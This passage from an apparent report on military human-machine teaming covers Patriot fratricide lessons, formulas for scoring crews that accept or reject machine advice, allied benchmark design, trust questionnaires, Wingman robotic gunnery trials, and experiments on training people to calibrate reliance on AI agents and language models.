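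Changing how people trained was harder. Hawley's team and the army's air-defence school tested deliberate practice with members of a working Patriot unit, and he reported positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving people to new posts before they could become experts. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

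The British board made 12 recommendations, including more research into IFF failures and closer coordination over airspace. The senior officer who reviewed its work also recommended that every aircraft have its IFF checked for a response after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

### What a common standard could have altered

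The IFF check after take-off is a good candidate for an allied standard because the aircraft and the controller may come from different countries. Such a check could have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft reached Iraq. Allies could also require planners to compare flight routes with the positions of missile batteries, and each battery's crew to confirm before going on duty that they have the current codes and a working link to headquarters.

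But coalition aircraft already shared Mode 1, and the battery still lacked the codes. As with artillery shells, an agreement helps only if each unit carries it out. A commander might also have good reason to break the rule about communications, because a battery with a poor radio link could be better than none if missiles were about to hit troops in Kuwait.

A training standard based on hours or course completion might have changed nothing, because the crew had already qualified. A more useful standard would have tested crews in realistic scenarios that mixed incoming missiles with false alarms and friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Examiners would have had to count missed missiles as well as mistaken shots, since a crew could avoid every mistaken shot by never firing. Allies could have agreed on such a test without agreeing on how long each country should train its crews.

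No training standard could have given the crew that shot down the Tornado more than a minute or narrowed the criteria in their software. Common training among allies would not have directly addressed the second shootdown either, because everyone involved was American. The officer did not realise, or did not remember, that making the launchers ready would make them fire. Examiners could have caught that misunderstanding only by testing the headquarters and its batteries together, with the software in automatic mode and a false missile on the screen.

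## How to measure a human-machine team

Testers have to score people and a machine together to find out whether they work well as a team. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have passed separate tests of each of its tasks.

### From the machine's accuracy to the team's

Suppose a machine examines 100 alerts and answers yes or no to whether each one shows a missile launcher. It answers 90 correctly, and an operator working without it would answer 80 correctly. A crew then sees the machine's answers and accepts or reverses each one. If the crew accepts 95 percent of the right answers and reverses 40 percent of the wrong ones, it keeps 85.5 of the 90 right answers on average and corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The team therefore averages 89.5 correct answers, more than the operator alone but slightly fewer than the machine alone.

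The general formula is:

team accuracy = (p × a) + ((1 − p) × r)

Here p is the share of alerts that the machine gets right, a is the share of its right answers that the crew accepts, and r is the share of its wrong answers that the crew rejects. Three crews with the same machine could score as follows:

| Crew | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
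| Trusting | 95% | 40% | 89.5 |
| Watchful | 95% | 70% | 92.5 |
| Sceptical | 80% | 80% | 80 |

The sceptical crew catches the most errors but has the worst score, because it rejects 18 right answers while correcting 8 wrong ones. An operator who ignored the machine and was right 80 percent of the time would get the same result.

A crew matches the accuracy of the machine alone when r = p × (1 − a) / (1 − p), where p is the share of the machine's answers that are right, a is the share of those right answers the crew accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the crew accepts 95 percent of its right answers, r is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 45 percent. A crew that rejects fewer than 45 percent of the wrong answers makes the results worse. Because the machine gives nine right answers for every wrong one, a percentage point of acceptance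 affects the results nine times as much as a percentage point of rejection.

Suppose one ally's crews perform like the trusting crew and another's like the watchful crew. Both allies' software would have the same certificate, but the first ally's crews would make 30 more mistakes in every 1,000 alerts. A commander would need to know a and r for each ally's crews as well as the machine's accuracy.

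The formula simplifies most military work. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, although missing a launcher may do more harm than a false alarm. It also assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces the right one. But if the machine were choosing among several river crossings, the watchful crew might reject a bad site and then pick another bad one. If the crew found the right replacement only half the time, its score would fall to 89. Whole plans, including those that the US Air Force has tested with British and Canadian operators, are even harder to score.

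### Better than what?

The trusting crew does 9.5 points better than an operator alone but half a point worse than the machine alone. Both a supplier who advertises an improvement to buyers and a critic who says the operators make the system worse could therefore be telling the truth, because they are using different baselines.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

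The results depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination trailed the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
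| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, an army that gives AI to its least experienced staff may find that they perform much better than before, but still worse than the AI would alone.

The type of task mattered too. On decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations performed 0.27 worse than the better of the human or AI alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations performed 0.19 better, though there were too few of these results to rule out zero. A military planner could therefore gain from AI when drafting courses of action with a chatbot but lose when choosing one of them. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

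The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments and extract the results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used it to analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

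Two findings differ from those of 2024. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, as was dividing the work, for instance by giving people and AI different parts of a task. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone. These are associations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include this second comparison because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on the AI alone.

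These averages cannot predict how a particular headquarters will do. The participants in the earlier collection included doctors, students and people doing paid tasks online, and results varied widely between experiments. Comparing a team with the better of the person or machine working alone is also a demanding test, because a commander usually has to choose between them before knowing which will do better.

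If the machine is not allowed to act alone, the practical alternative to the team is the person alone. Testers should still measure the machine alone, because operators whose team scores below it are rejecting too many good answers or missing too many bad ones. A lower score is not enough reason to remove the operators, who may be there to take responsibility or to deal with situations that the test did not include.

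### The testing session at the Seoul summit

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) records the main points of a session on testing human-machine teams, held by researchers and an army officer at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summit in Seoul in September 2024. David Helmer, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, said that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether people do so. They also often overlook the possibility that a person will overrule the machine when it is correct. In terms of the formula, they measure p and assume a and r are both close to 100 percent.

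The session's summary compares a machine that is 95 percent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct with one that is 90 percent reliable but works better with its operators. The less reliable machine may make the better team. If crews accept 95 percent of right answers from both machines but reject only 20 percent of the first machine's errors and 70 percent of the second's, they judge 91.25 percent of the first machine's answers correctly and 92.5 percent of the second's. In that case, a ministry that compared only the machines would buy the one that makes the worse team.

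Testing people is difficult partly because few participants are available. Engineers can run software through an enormous number of cases, but Helmer and colleagues say that for most systems testers can get tens of participants at best. A crew that works through the 100 alerts sees only ten wrong answers. If it catches four, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, so the testers could not tell a trusting crew from a watchful one. If it caught 40 out of 100 wrong answers, the range would narrow to 30 to 50 percent. But the crew would need to work through 1,000 alerts to see that many errors unless the testers planted extra ones, and planting many more could make operators more suspicious than they would be at work.

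Simulated operators would solve the problem of finding enough people for tests, but Helmer said that nobody could yet simulate them in a validated way. He also noted that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when changes are hard to make.

Other speakers discussed how armed forces would use the results. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, wanted tests to cover the user's training and understanding of the system. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army argued for judging outcomes instead of prescribing inputs. For training, that would mean testing what operators can do rather than counting their training hours. Manoj Harjani, of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, warned that arguments about a standard could become arguments about who wrote it. He also considered complete interoperability between countries'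 testing methods unrealistic.

The organisers also polled the audience, about a fifth of whom worked mainly in testing. More than half agreed that human-centred testing means evaluating how effective AI systems are with human operators. But more disagreed than agreed that it means measuring human performance with those systems, even though evaluating effectiveness with operators seems to require measuring how well they perform.

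### Time, workload and other measures

Researchers have no shared set of measures for human-machine teams. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the measures then in use and found no agreed set for benchmarking. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) still described a need for standardised benchmarks.

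American officials have reached a similar conclusion. A manual from the US Department of Defense, or DoD (2024), took effect in December 2024 and sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions. DoD's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), describes tests of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as critical to avoiding costly rework. But in September 2025 the department admitted in its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that its models and measures for such teams were "not yet comprehensive or mature".

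**Time.** A careful crew may be too slow. Suppose alerts arrive once a minute and the watchful crew takes 90 seconds over each. In an hour it answers 40 of the 60 alerts and gets 37 right. If the machine's answers stand for the other 20, the team gets 55 right, one more than the machine alone. If unchecked alerts count as failures, the team gets only 37. Testers therefore have to decide in advance what happens to alerts the crew has no time to check. Measuring speed alone would favour a crew that accepted every machine answer immediately.

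Testers can measure workload by asking operators how hard they are working, or by looking for signs of stress in their heartbeat, blood or saliva. Too little work can also be a problem, since a bored operator may report a comfortable workload while paying no attention. Counting how often the operator intervenes does not reliably reveal inattention, because the count does not show whether the interventions were correct. If a machine gets 90 of 100 answers right, a crew that overrules ten of them raises the score to 100 if all ten were wrong, but lowers it to 80 if all ten were right.

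**Situation awareness** is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Testers can pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask operators where the friendly units are. However, an operator may know exactly what is on the screen and still be wrong about the world. For example, the Patriot crew could have perfectly described the symbol that wrongly indicated an anti-radiation missile.

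Testers can measure a team's communication by recording who tells whom about a problem and how quickly, and by analysing the words they use. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) examined transcripts of only four runs from a 2020 US Army trial of armed robotic vehicles. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6 to 8 percent of what crews said, but about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. Even if the pattern is real, teaching crews to say "look" more often would not necessarily make them better at finding targets.

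To measure how a team recovers from failures, testers can cut the link to a robot or freeze a display, then time how long the crew takes to notice and resume its task. This shows how the team handles an obvious breakdown, but not whether it would notice a wrong answer from a machine that was otherwise working normally.

### Trust questionnaires

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to study trust. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon's operational testers, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST. People rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four are about how well they understand the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about how well it performs, such as "The system helps me achieve my goals".

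In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, published in April 2022, Porter and Fealing recommended using the scale with any system, including to predict when operators would misuse the system or fail to use it. An experiment they published that July under the same main title (Porter and Fealing, 2022) did not support this. They asked 294 people recruited online to sort full cartridges from empty casings. Participants could do this by hand or leave it to Helper, a simulated AI that was right 90 percent of the time for some of them and 60 percent for the others.

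Participants first decided case by case whether to let Helper choose. They then handed over or kept four cases at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. More people tended to sort by hand when the penalty was high. But participants' TOAST scores at the end had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how strongly the penalty affected their choices. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups during this stage, although neither version of Helper had become less accurate.

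This finding does not make trust irrelevant. The participants were earning a dollar or two, no soldier needed the cartridges, and the researchers compared trust with people's reactions to risk, not with how much they used Helper overall. But the finding is a good reason not to certify operators from a questionnaire, because an operator can sincerely agree that she understands a system's limitations and then accept its next mistake.

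Researchers have questioned other trust scales too. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested whether a popular survey biases people's answers. Researchers can use questionnaires to find out why a crew rejects good advice. But they have to watch what the crew does to find out whether its trust is well calibrated. They need to see how it responds when the machine is right and when it is wrong, in conditions where the machine is reliable and where it is not.

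### Wingman's gunnery tests

The US Army's Wingman project tried to put a human-machine team through an existing test for human crews. Soldiers in a command vehicle controlled an armed robotic Humvee. According to *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics* (Udvare, 2018), the aim was to make the Humvee the first robotic vehicle to qualify on Scout Gunnery Table VI. On this course, crews fight ten engagements against 16 targets and need 700 of 1,000 points to qualify. Crews of ordinary vehicles generally have to pass it every year, so the army already had a baseline for comparison.

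In October 2018, one crew of soldiers and one of Marines became the first troops to operate the system, at Fort Benning in Georgia. An engineer drove the command vehicle for both crews. The results that Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, published cover seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points:

| Run | Soldiers: engagements qualified (points) | Marines: engagements qualified (points) |
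|---|---|---|
| 22 October, no ammunition | 4 (519) | 3 (477) |
| 23 October, live | 3 (306) | 2 (178) |
| 24 October, blanks | 7 (655) | 5 (543) |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 7 (672) | 4 (516) |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 7 (683) | 6 (601) |
| 25 October, no ammunition | 7 (677) | 6 (579) |
| 25 October, live | 4 (563) | 2 (327) |

Both crews improved in runs without live ammunition, but neither came close to matching its best scores from those runs when firing live. The weapon was partly to blame. In the soldiers' last live run, it repeatedly jumped as the gunner pulled the trigger, and once it fired at far too high an angle. In the Marines' run, it kept firing after the gunner had released the safety switch. The final score combines the crew's skill with the machine's faults. A commander needs this combined measure of the team, but a trainer would have to separate the two.

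The live runs also differed from the task the designers had in mind. A safety rule kept the robotic vehicle stationary, with blocks under its wheels, while the weapon was loaded. The automatic aiming function the crews had used in simulation was off, so the gunners aimed by remote control. Some of the trouble came from the training equipment, because the gunner had practised with a gamepad whose buttons differed from those on the real handle.

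The crews trusted the robotic vehicle less after losing contact with it, and the display gave no instructions for restoring the link. They asked to practise handling such failures. They also asked to train on more varied courses, because repeating one scenario could make them overconfident. Nobody reported information overload, and the person driving the robotic vehicle often had too little to do.

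In the army's 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, four crews of robotic vehicles scored 299, 600, 684 and 685 out of 700 in live gunnery. Two crews qualified on all seven engagements. But the soldiers did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automation. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who drove the vehicles rated them on average 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability. As Brewer and colleagues note, the technology was new and had technical problems, so this caution may have been sensible. The scores show that soldiers can fight well with a remotely controlled weapon, but are weak evidence of how well they would do with a machine that drives and aims on its own.

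Neither set of results includes a pass on the full course of ten engagements. The project did show that a test for human crews can expose problems in a mixed team, and that a good score does not prove that people and automation worked together.

### What an allied benchmark would have to specify

A benchmark needs a task specific enough for every ally to repeat, such as "Decide within one minute whether each alert shows a missile launcher." The allies also need to agree on how to count unanswered alerts and whether a missed launcher is worse than a false alarm.

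Testers would then need at least two baselines on the same alerts: operators alone and the machine alone. Where an older system does the same job, its crews provide a third baseline, as ordinary vehicle crews did for Wingman. With only one baseline, an ally could choose the comparison that made its team look best.

The benchmark must also state who is in the crew and how they have trained. The Marines in Wingman taught machine-gun tactics, and the soldiers came from a brigade that trains cavalry troops and had already qualified on a gunnery course. Ordinary units might do worse, so if each ally sends its best instructors, commanders will not learn from the results what to expect from the crew on duty.

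Allies would also have to agree on the test conditions: which automatic functions are on, what other information the crew has, how often the machine is wrong, and what fails during the test. Some alerts should come from places or weather in which the machine is less reliable, because an average can hide the fact that a crew does well in summer and badly in snow.

How the allies define the pass mark matters as much as how high they set it. In their last live run, Wingman's soldiers earned 80 percent of the available points but qualified on only four of seven engagements. They would have passed a test that required 70 percent overall and failed one that required 70 percent in every engagement. For alerts, the allies could require a team to do at least as well as the better of its two baselines, and set a separate limit on missed launchers. They would also need enough test cases to be reasonably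 sure of the result. If twenty operators each see ten wrong answers, the allies have 200 responses for measuring a country's average but only ten for judging each operator.

Finally, the benchmark must define when a result expires. Boardman argued in Seoul that testing must be repeated whenever the environment or the way people use a system changes, possibly at short notice during an operation. Even an improvement to the machine can make an old result misleading. If an update raises the machine's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent and the watchful crew behaves as before, the team's score rises from 92.5 to 93.75. But the machine alone would now score 95, so the crew, which used to improve the results, now makes them worse. If the crew still accepts 95 percent of the machine's correct answers, it would have to catch 95 percent of the remaining errors to match the machine alone. Rerunning the machine's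 part of the test after each update would show when to bring the crews back for retesting.

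## Experiments in training people to work with an AI agent

Few researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether training can help crews accept fewer of a machine's mistakes or reject less of its good advice. In such experiments, groups receive different training and then attempt the same task. In 2022 the National Academies committee found much knowledge about training teams of people, but none devoted explicitly to teams that include AI.

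The committee described three methods that researchers could adapt from human teams. In procedural training, a team repeats a standard task until it follows the procedure reliably. In cross-training, each member learns the others' jobs. In perturbation training, instructors disrupt the task, for example by cutting a radio link, so the team has to find another way to work. The committee wanted teams to practise with both accurate and inaccurate AI. But it thought courses would have to concentrate on the task itself until machines understood the basics of teamwork.

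### Two ways to train a drone crew

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attempt to teach people teamwork with a fairly limited autonomous agent. The researchers recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, and formed 30 teams of three to fly a simulated drone. In each team, one participant was the navigator, another was the photographer, and the third member was the pilot. The researchers told participants that the pilot was a computer program, but it was a person in another room following a script. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers study an agent that nobody has built yet and make it fail when they choose.

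The teams had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator told the pilot where each target was and gave the speed and altitude limits. The pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera. The photographer then took the picture and told the others whether it was good enough. They communicated by text chat.

Every team had a 30-minute slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams, the control group, learned only the controls, their roles and the basic sequence of messages. Another ten received coordination training, with slides that encouraged them to share essential information. In their practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending information or asking for what was missing. The researchers hoped participants would get used to sending information before anyone asked for it.

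The last ten teams received calibration training. Their slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. In their practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told them to resend the message because the agent might be malfunctioning.

Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went normally, and each of the others included two failures. Sometimes the equipment failed, for example when the photographer could no longer send messages to the pilot. At other times the agent failed, for example by misunderstanding a message and setting the wrong speed. In the last mission, a simulated hacker took over the drone and flew it towards an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course.

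| Result, compared with the control group | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing targets quickly | Better | No significant difference |
| Overcoming the agent's failures | Better | No significant difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Agreeing at the end that "I trusted the pilot" | No significant difference | Higher |

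Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the agent's failures. They suggest that equipment failures required teams to find new routes for information, while coordination training had covered only the usual exchange. For instance, a photographer who could not reach the pilot had to go through the navigator. Perturbation training might have prepared teams better for this. When the agent misunderstood, the team mostly had to keep sending it correct information promptly, which was much closer to what the coordination teams had practised.

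The agent did part of the teaching by setting an example for the coordination teams during the practice mission. It then went back to its slower script, but these teams kept volunteering more information, relative to how often they had to ask for it, than the other groups did. An army could build similar behaviour into a simulator fairly cheaply. However, the coordination teams also saw different slides, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agent's example from the effect of telling people to share information.

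### Why steadier trust did not improve the results

Participants rated their trust in the pilot on a five-point scale after the first and last missions. Ratings in the calibration teams stayed about the same, and after the last mission they were higher than in the other two groups. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence, so the evidence for steadier trust comes from a single question.

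Even if the effect is real, trust can improve performance only if it changes what people do. In this experiment, participants who doubted the pilot could keep trying to correct it or give up on the target, but they could not fly the drone themselves.

Knowing when to distrust the route-planning program would help a planner only if she had another way to plan routes. The program is right 95 percent of the time in dry weather but only 60 percent after a flood. Suppose that half of all requests come after floods, and that a planner working by hand gets 80 percent right in any weather. If she always uses the program, 77.5 percent of her routes will be right. If she plans by hand after floods, the figure rises to 87.5 percent. But if she has no time to plan by hand, it stays at 77.5 percent however well she understands the program.

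A team can also know that a machine has failed without knowing what to do about it. The coordination teams trusted the pilot less after its failures, but they overcame more of those failures than the control group did. An instructor who chose between the two courses by trust scores would have picked the one with no measurable effect on performance.

Steady trust may not be well calibrated. The pilot had repeatedly misunderstood messages and had finally flown towards the enemy, so some loss of trust was arguably reasonable. To find out which group's trust was best calibrated, the researchers would have had to compare each group's trust with how often the pilot did its job correctly.

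The experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit. The researchers analysed three agent failures per team, or 30 for each kind of training. If calibration training raised the share of failures that teams overcame from 40 to 60 percent, an experiment of this size would detect the improvement only about a third of the time, even if each failure were independent of the others. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too little statistical power to detect some effects. Their result is a reason to doubt that warning people about an agent is enough, but it does not prove that such warnings are useless.

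### Telling trainees when to use the agent

Unlike the drone crews, who had to work with their pilot, a planner can often choose not to use her software. In *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) studied how to get people to use an agent at all. The US Army Research Laboratory supported the study, in which eight volunteers played a virtual-reality game, building railway lines for two growing networks at once. They could do everything by hand or ask a software agent aloud to add a station or move a train.

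Four of the eight players practised however they liked. The other four had scaffolded practice, in which an instructor guides learners closely at first. In one session, an experimenter told them what to ask the agent to do and when. In the next, they had to use the agent every 30 seconds, for whatever they wanted to do next. In the test sessions that followed, all four scaffolded players still used the agent, about once for every 12 actions of their own. Only one of the players who had practised however they liked used it. But the scaffolded players did not deliver more passengers, which was the measure of performance.

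Wu and colleagues repeated the scaffolded training with five more volunteers, who also all used the agent, but this time they had no comparison group. The paper refers to 11 people with scaffolded training, but the two groups add up to nine.

*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two kinds of practice on a logistics and supply task that was new to the participants. Early guidance again led to much more robust teamwork with the agent, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher. Using the agent made the most difference in the periods of the game when the stakes were highest.

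That last finding could be useful to a headquarters. Software might help a planner little on a quiet morning, but a lot when a bridge is hit and she has to reroute 120 vehicles while answering the radio. However, Lange and colleagues found the pattern in an analysis after the experiment, so researchers should test it directly before an army bases a course on it.

Predictably, people use an agent more after an instructor has made them use it every 30 seconds. Whether this is good depends on how reliable the agent is. If the software started to make mistakes, the same habit could make an operator more prone to automation bias, and the railway game did not test for this. If allies measured teamwork by how often operators consulted the machine, they would reward a crew that simply trusted it as much as one that watched it for mistakes.

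### What trainees want to know about the agent

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared two ways of introducing people to an agent before a mission. The 60 participants were students and staff at a university, and nearly all had played video games regularly. Each participant flew one aircraft in a simulation while a rule-based program flew another. The team earned points for identifying targets and their weapons, but an aircraft had to fly within range of a weapon to identify that weapon. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense for the agent to do the dangerous work.

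Twenty people read a six-page document on how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 learned how to give it commands but practised without it. Everyone then flew four rounds of four minutes each.

Both prepared groups sent the agent after weapons more often than the control group, especially in the first two rounds. By the end, the control group was starting to do the same. The three groups' average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised with the agent and 1,275 for the control group. Individual scores within each group varied far more than these averages did.

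The document seems to have made people cautious. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent, an approach that reliably earned about 1,300 points. To score much higher, they had to take some risks themselves and finish early, but many who tried this lost more points than they gained. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it run in its automatic mode, but they reported more effort and frustration.

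In interviews, 23 participants said it was valuable to know how the agent chose its route and targets, because this helped them anticipate what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most thought the exact formulas behind its decisions were too complicated to use during the game. Participants with AI experience wanted more technical detail than the others.

These preferences fit Boardman and Butcher's view that to control a system, people need to be able to predict what it will do. However, the training did not clearly give people this ability. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do next, the readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, those who had practised with it 1.84, and the control group 1.50. These differences could be due to chance. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, but they did not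 test the combination. The document would be the easiest part for allies to share, because they could translate it and revise it after each update.

Knowledge of one agent may be of little use with the next, so general teamwork skills would be more valuable to an alliance whose members use different software. *There's no “I” in HAT*, by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, lists such skills for American military training. For example, people in any human-machine team should understand the team's roles and what the agent can do, and they need to be more adaptable as the agent takes on more responsibility. The list draws heavily on research into human teams, and the paper did not test whether a course could teach these skills.

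*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), published online in March, investigated whether people can be trained efficiently in teamwork skills that improve their collaboration with agents. Research on this is still scattered. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the empirical studies and found that they often focus on a single phase of a team's development or a single problem, such as trust calibration, and overlook the need to adapt.

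### When a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more

Many armies will start with a short general introduction to AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides some evidence that this could backfire. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

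People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They think complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it too much, and those with a lot know its limits.

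If this is right, a half-day introduction to AI could make one ally's operators more likely to defer to an AI system. Another ally's operators, if they had studied AI for years, might be less likely to defer to the same system. A common standard that required only an introductory course could leave some crews worse at supervising the system than before, and attendance records would not show the decline.

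But this was a survey, and none of the participants took a course. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways that affect how they take advice. The percentages also include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that people rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both.

The participants also did barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing between friend and enemy would give 2.5. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. An experienced air-defence operator has good reason to trust her own judgement, so she could respond quite differently to a course on AI.

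*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The civilians changed their answers almost as often in either case.

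This is encouraging, because responding to evidence of reliability is a large part of trust calibration. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its responsible use, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have changed fewer answers because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

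If skill at the task does explain much of the difference, that would fit the suggestion by Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule a machine. Armies should then be careful about cutting ordinary training to make room for courses on AI.

### Changing the machine instead of the operator

Armies could also avoid some training by buying machines that report when they are likely to be wrong. Engineers can build this feature once for all users, while instructors have to train each new operator.

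*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, an American research company. Participants worked with two programs that labelled pictures of things such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Both programs labelled 80 percent of the pictures correctly. Before entering each label, the program indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to type a label instead.

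The programs calculated confidence in their answers differently. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability and picks the label with the highest one. One program used that probability as its confidence, but such probabilities are often high even when the label is wrong. The other program used a second neural network that the researchers had trained to predict whether the first network's label was correct. This second program's confidence was a much better guide to its mistakes.

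In the first round of the experiment, with eight participants and 50 pictures per session, the results were:

| Average per session | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times the person took over needlessly | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each program made about ten errors in 50 pictures. With better self-assessment, people caught about 76 percent of the errors, up from about 53 percent, and left about 90 percent of the correct labels alone, up from 77 percent. A second round with another eight participants had similar results.

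However, the task was easy for people. The researchers had chosen clear pictures of single objects, and participants could probably have labelled nearly all of them correctly without the machine, so they mainly had to decide when to pay attention. In the rail yard, an analyst who learns that the software is unsure about a vehicle under snow may not know what it is either. Another limitation is that all 16 participants had previous experience with AI.

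When a machine makes a mistake, its self-assessment can be wrong too. Warmsley and colleagues note that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations. The Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down met all the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence score based on those criteria would have been high. The crew needed to learn from a source outside the machine that the criteria were too broad for that war.

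### Advice from language models

Newer studies have looked at language models, whose fluent writing can make their mistakes harder to notice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such models often express high certainty, and that readers take a plain statement as a confident one. It proposes that models express doubt in words such as "I'm not sure" or with a score, and that developers tell users when they have changed a model so that users can adjust their expectations.

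Results so far suggest that changes to the display can make people more or less willing to accept advice without making them better judges of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested three changes with 400 people who worked on logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures with a language model's help. The changes were a permanent warning, highlighting of low-confidence words in the model's output, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad). In some cases, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model. As with the sceptical crew, rejecting more good advice can cancel out the benefit of catching more errors.

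*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people received advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice for each type of data it had used, an explanation, or both. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8 percent with the overall advice alone to 66.9 percent with both additions. But the extra information only made people more likely to follow the AI, and did not make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

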